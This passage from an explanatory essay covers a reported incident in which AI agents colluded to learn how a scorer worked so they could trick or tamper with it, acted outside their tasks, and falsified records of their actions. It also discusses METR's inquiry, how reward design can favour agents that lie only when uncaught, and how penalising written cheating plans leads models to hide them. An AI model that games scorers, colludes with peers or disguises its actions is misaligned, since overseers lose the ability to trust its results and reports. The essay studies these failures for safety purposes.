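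The agents' reasoning supported the same conclusion. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that agents most often said they joined to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access and equipment that the group could share. Agents also joined because they were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised that the activity was outside their task. Individual agents therefore did not always join for the purpose of the joint project. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to work with other agents in some cases, which might explain their willingness, but METR did not have the remit to examine this.

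One influential agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to exploit. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, as one would expect if its interest depended on the connection. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time or budget instead.

METR called its answers preliminary, and the word "seemed" in its main finding is deliberate. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records, which were often millions of words or word fragments long. They had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model also behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. These reading agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that the reading agents had given them a misleading picture.

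The most direct test of the investigators' conclusion would have been to tell new copies of the agents that the scorer checked only the flag, and see whether they still tried to find out how the scorer worked. The investigators couldn't run this test either, because OpenAI had shut off access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. The agents' words and the answers they already had support the judgement of motive well, but nobody has tested whether the agents would have acted differently without the supposed motive.

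According to The Decoder, METR has urged AI companies to record incidents systematically and, for the most serious ones, to examine what "motives" were behind the behaviour and how training produced them.

### Whether to reward stated reasons

If evaluators can read an agent's reasons, training could reward good reasons and penalise bad ones. The case for doing this starts with a weakness of rewards that depend only on behaviour. *Reward Function Design*, a post collecting several arguments on the subject, calls these rewards "behaviorist" and points out that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying.

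The coin and the wall tied on reward, but the wrong motive can also earn more reward than the right one. Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to gain a point by lying, and the evaluator would catch and heavily penalise 90 of the lies. An agent that lies only when it won't get caught gains 10 points, while one that never lies gains none, so training favours the selective liar. More opportunities of the same kind would widen the gap. Better detection would narrow it, but wouldn't close it as long as the agent could recognise some lies that the evaluator would miss.

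*Reward Function Design* predicts that almost all current reward functions would eventually lead a sufficiently capable agent to pretend to cooperate. The argument is theoretical and mainly concerns a future kind of AI that learns somewhat as the brain does. It extends to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. The post offers no full solution, but suggests looking for rewards that depend on what happens inside the agent, and describes human social instincts as working this way. For example, a person can feel proud just by imagining a friend's approval, even when nobody is watching.

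A judge can look for an agent's motive in its chain of thought, but the agent also produces that text, so training can change it without changing the motive. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. The model learned to hide those plans and often went on cheating.

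Step-by-step feedback in mathematics is less exposed to this problem. A correct step is useful even if the model wrote it only to score well, because the reader can check it and build on it. A statement such as "I am doing this to help the user" is useful mainly if it is true, and a grader that sees only the text cannot check whether it is.

METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI's practice was to hide the reasoning from automated graders during training, so they could not directly reward an agent for making its reasoning sound acceptable. Training on the results can still change the reasoning as a side effect, and developers who keep adjusting the training until the reasoning looks harmless may end up selecting for harmless-looking text.

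The July incident gives some reason to think that this restraint preserves useful evidence. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained actions that they had successfully disguised, though only in small tests. Yet they did not seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, even though a scorer with full access would have seen it too. METR was not sure why, but suggested that the agents may have learned from OpenAI's training not to worry about scorers reading their thoughts, or may have picked up the idea from the paper about the test. Either way, the investigators could learn about the agents' motives from their reasoning, where the agents openly discussed how to cheat.

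The drawback is that training cannot use the agent's written reasoning directly. If an agent does the right thing but writes down a bad reason for it, a grader that checks only the result will reward it. Someone who reads the reasoning afterwards can still stop the agent, or look for a situation where the bad reason and a good one would lead to different actions. Rewarding what the agent does in that situation would influence its motive without grading what it writes.
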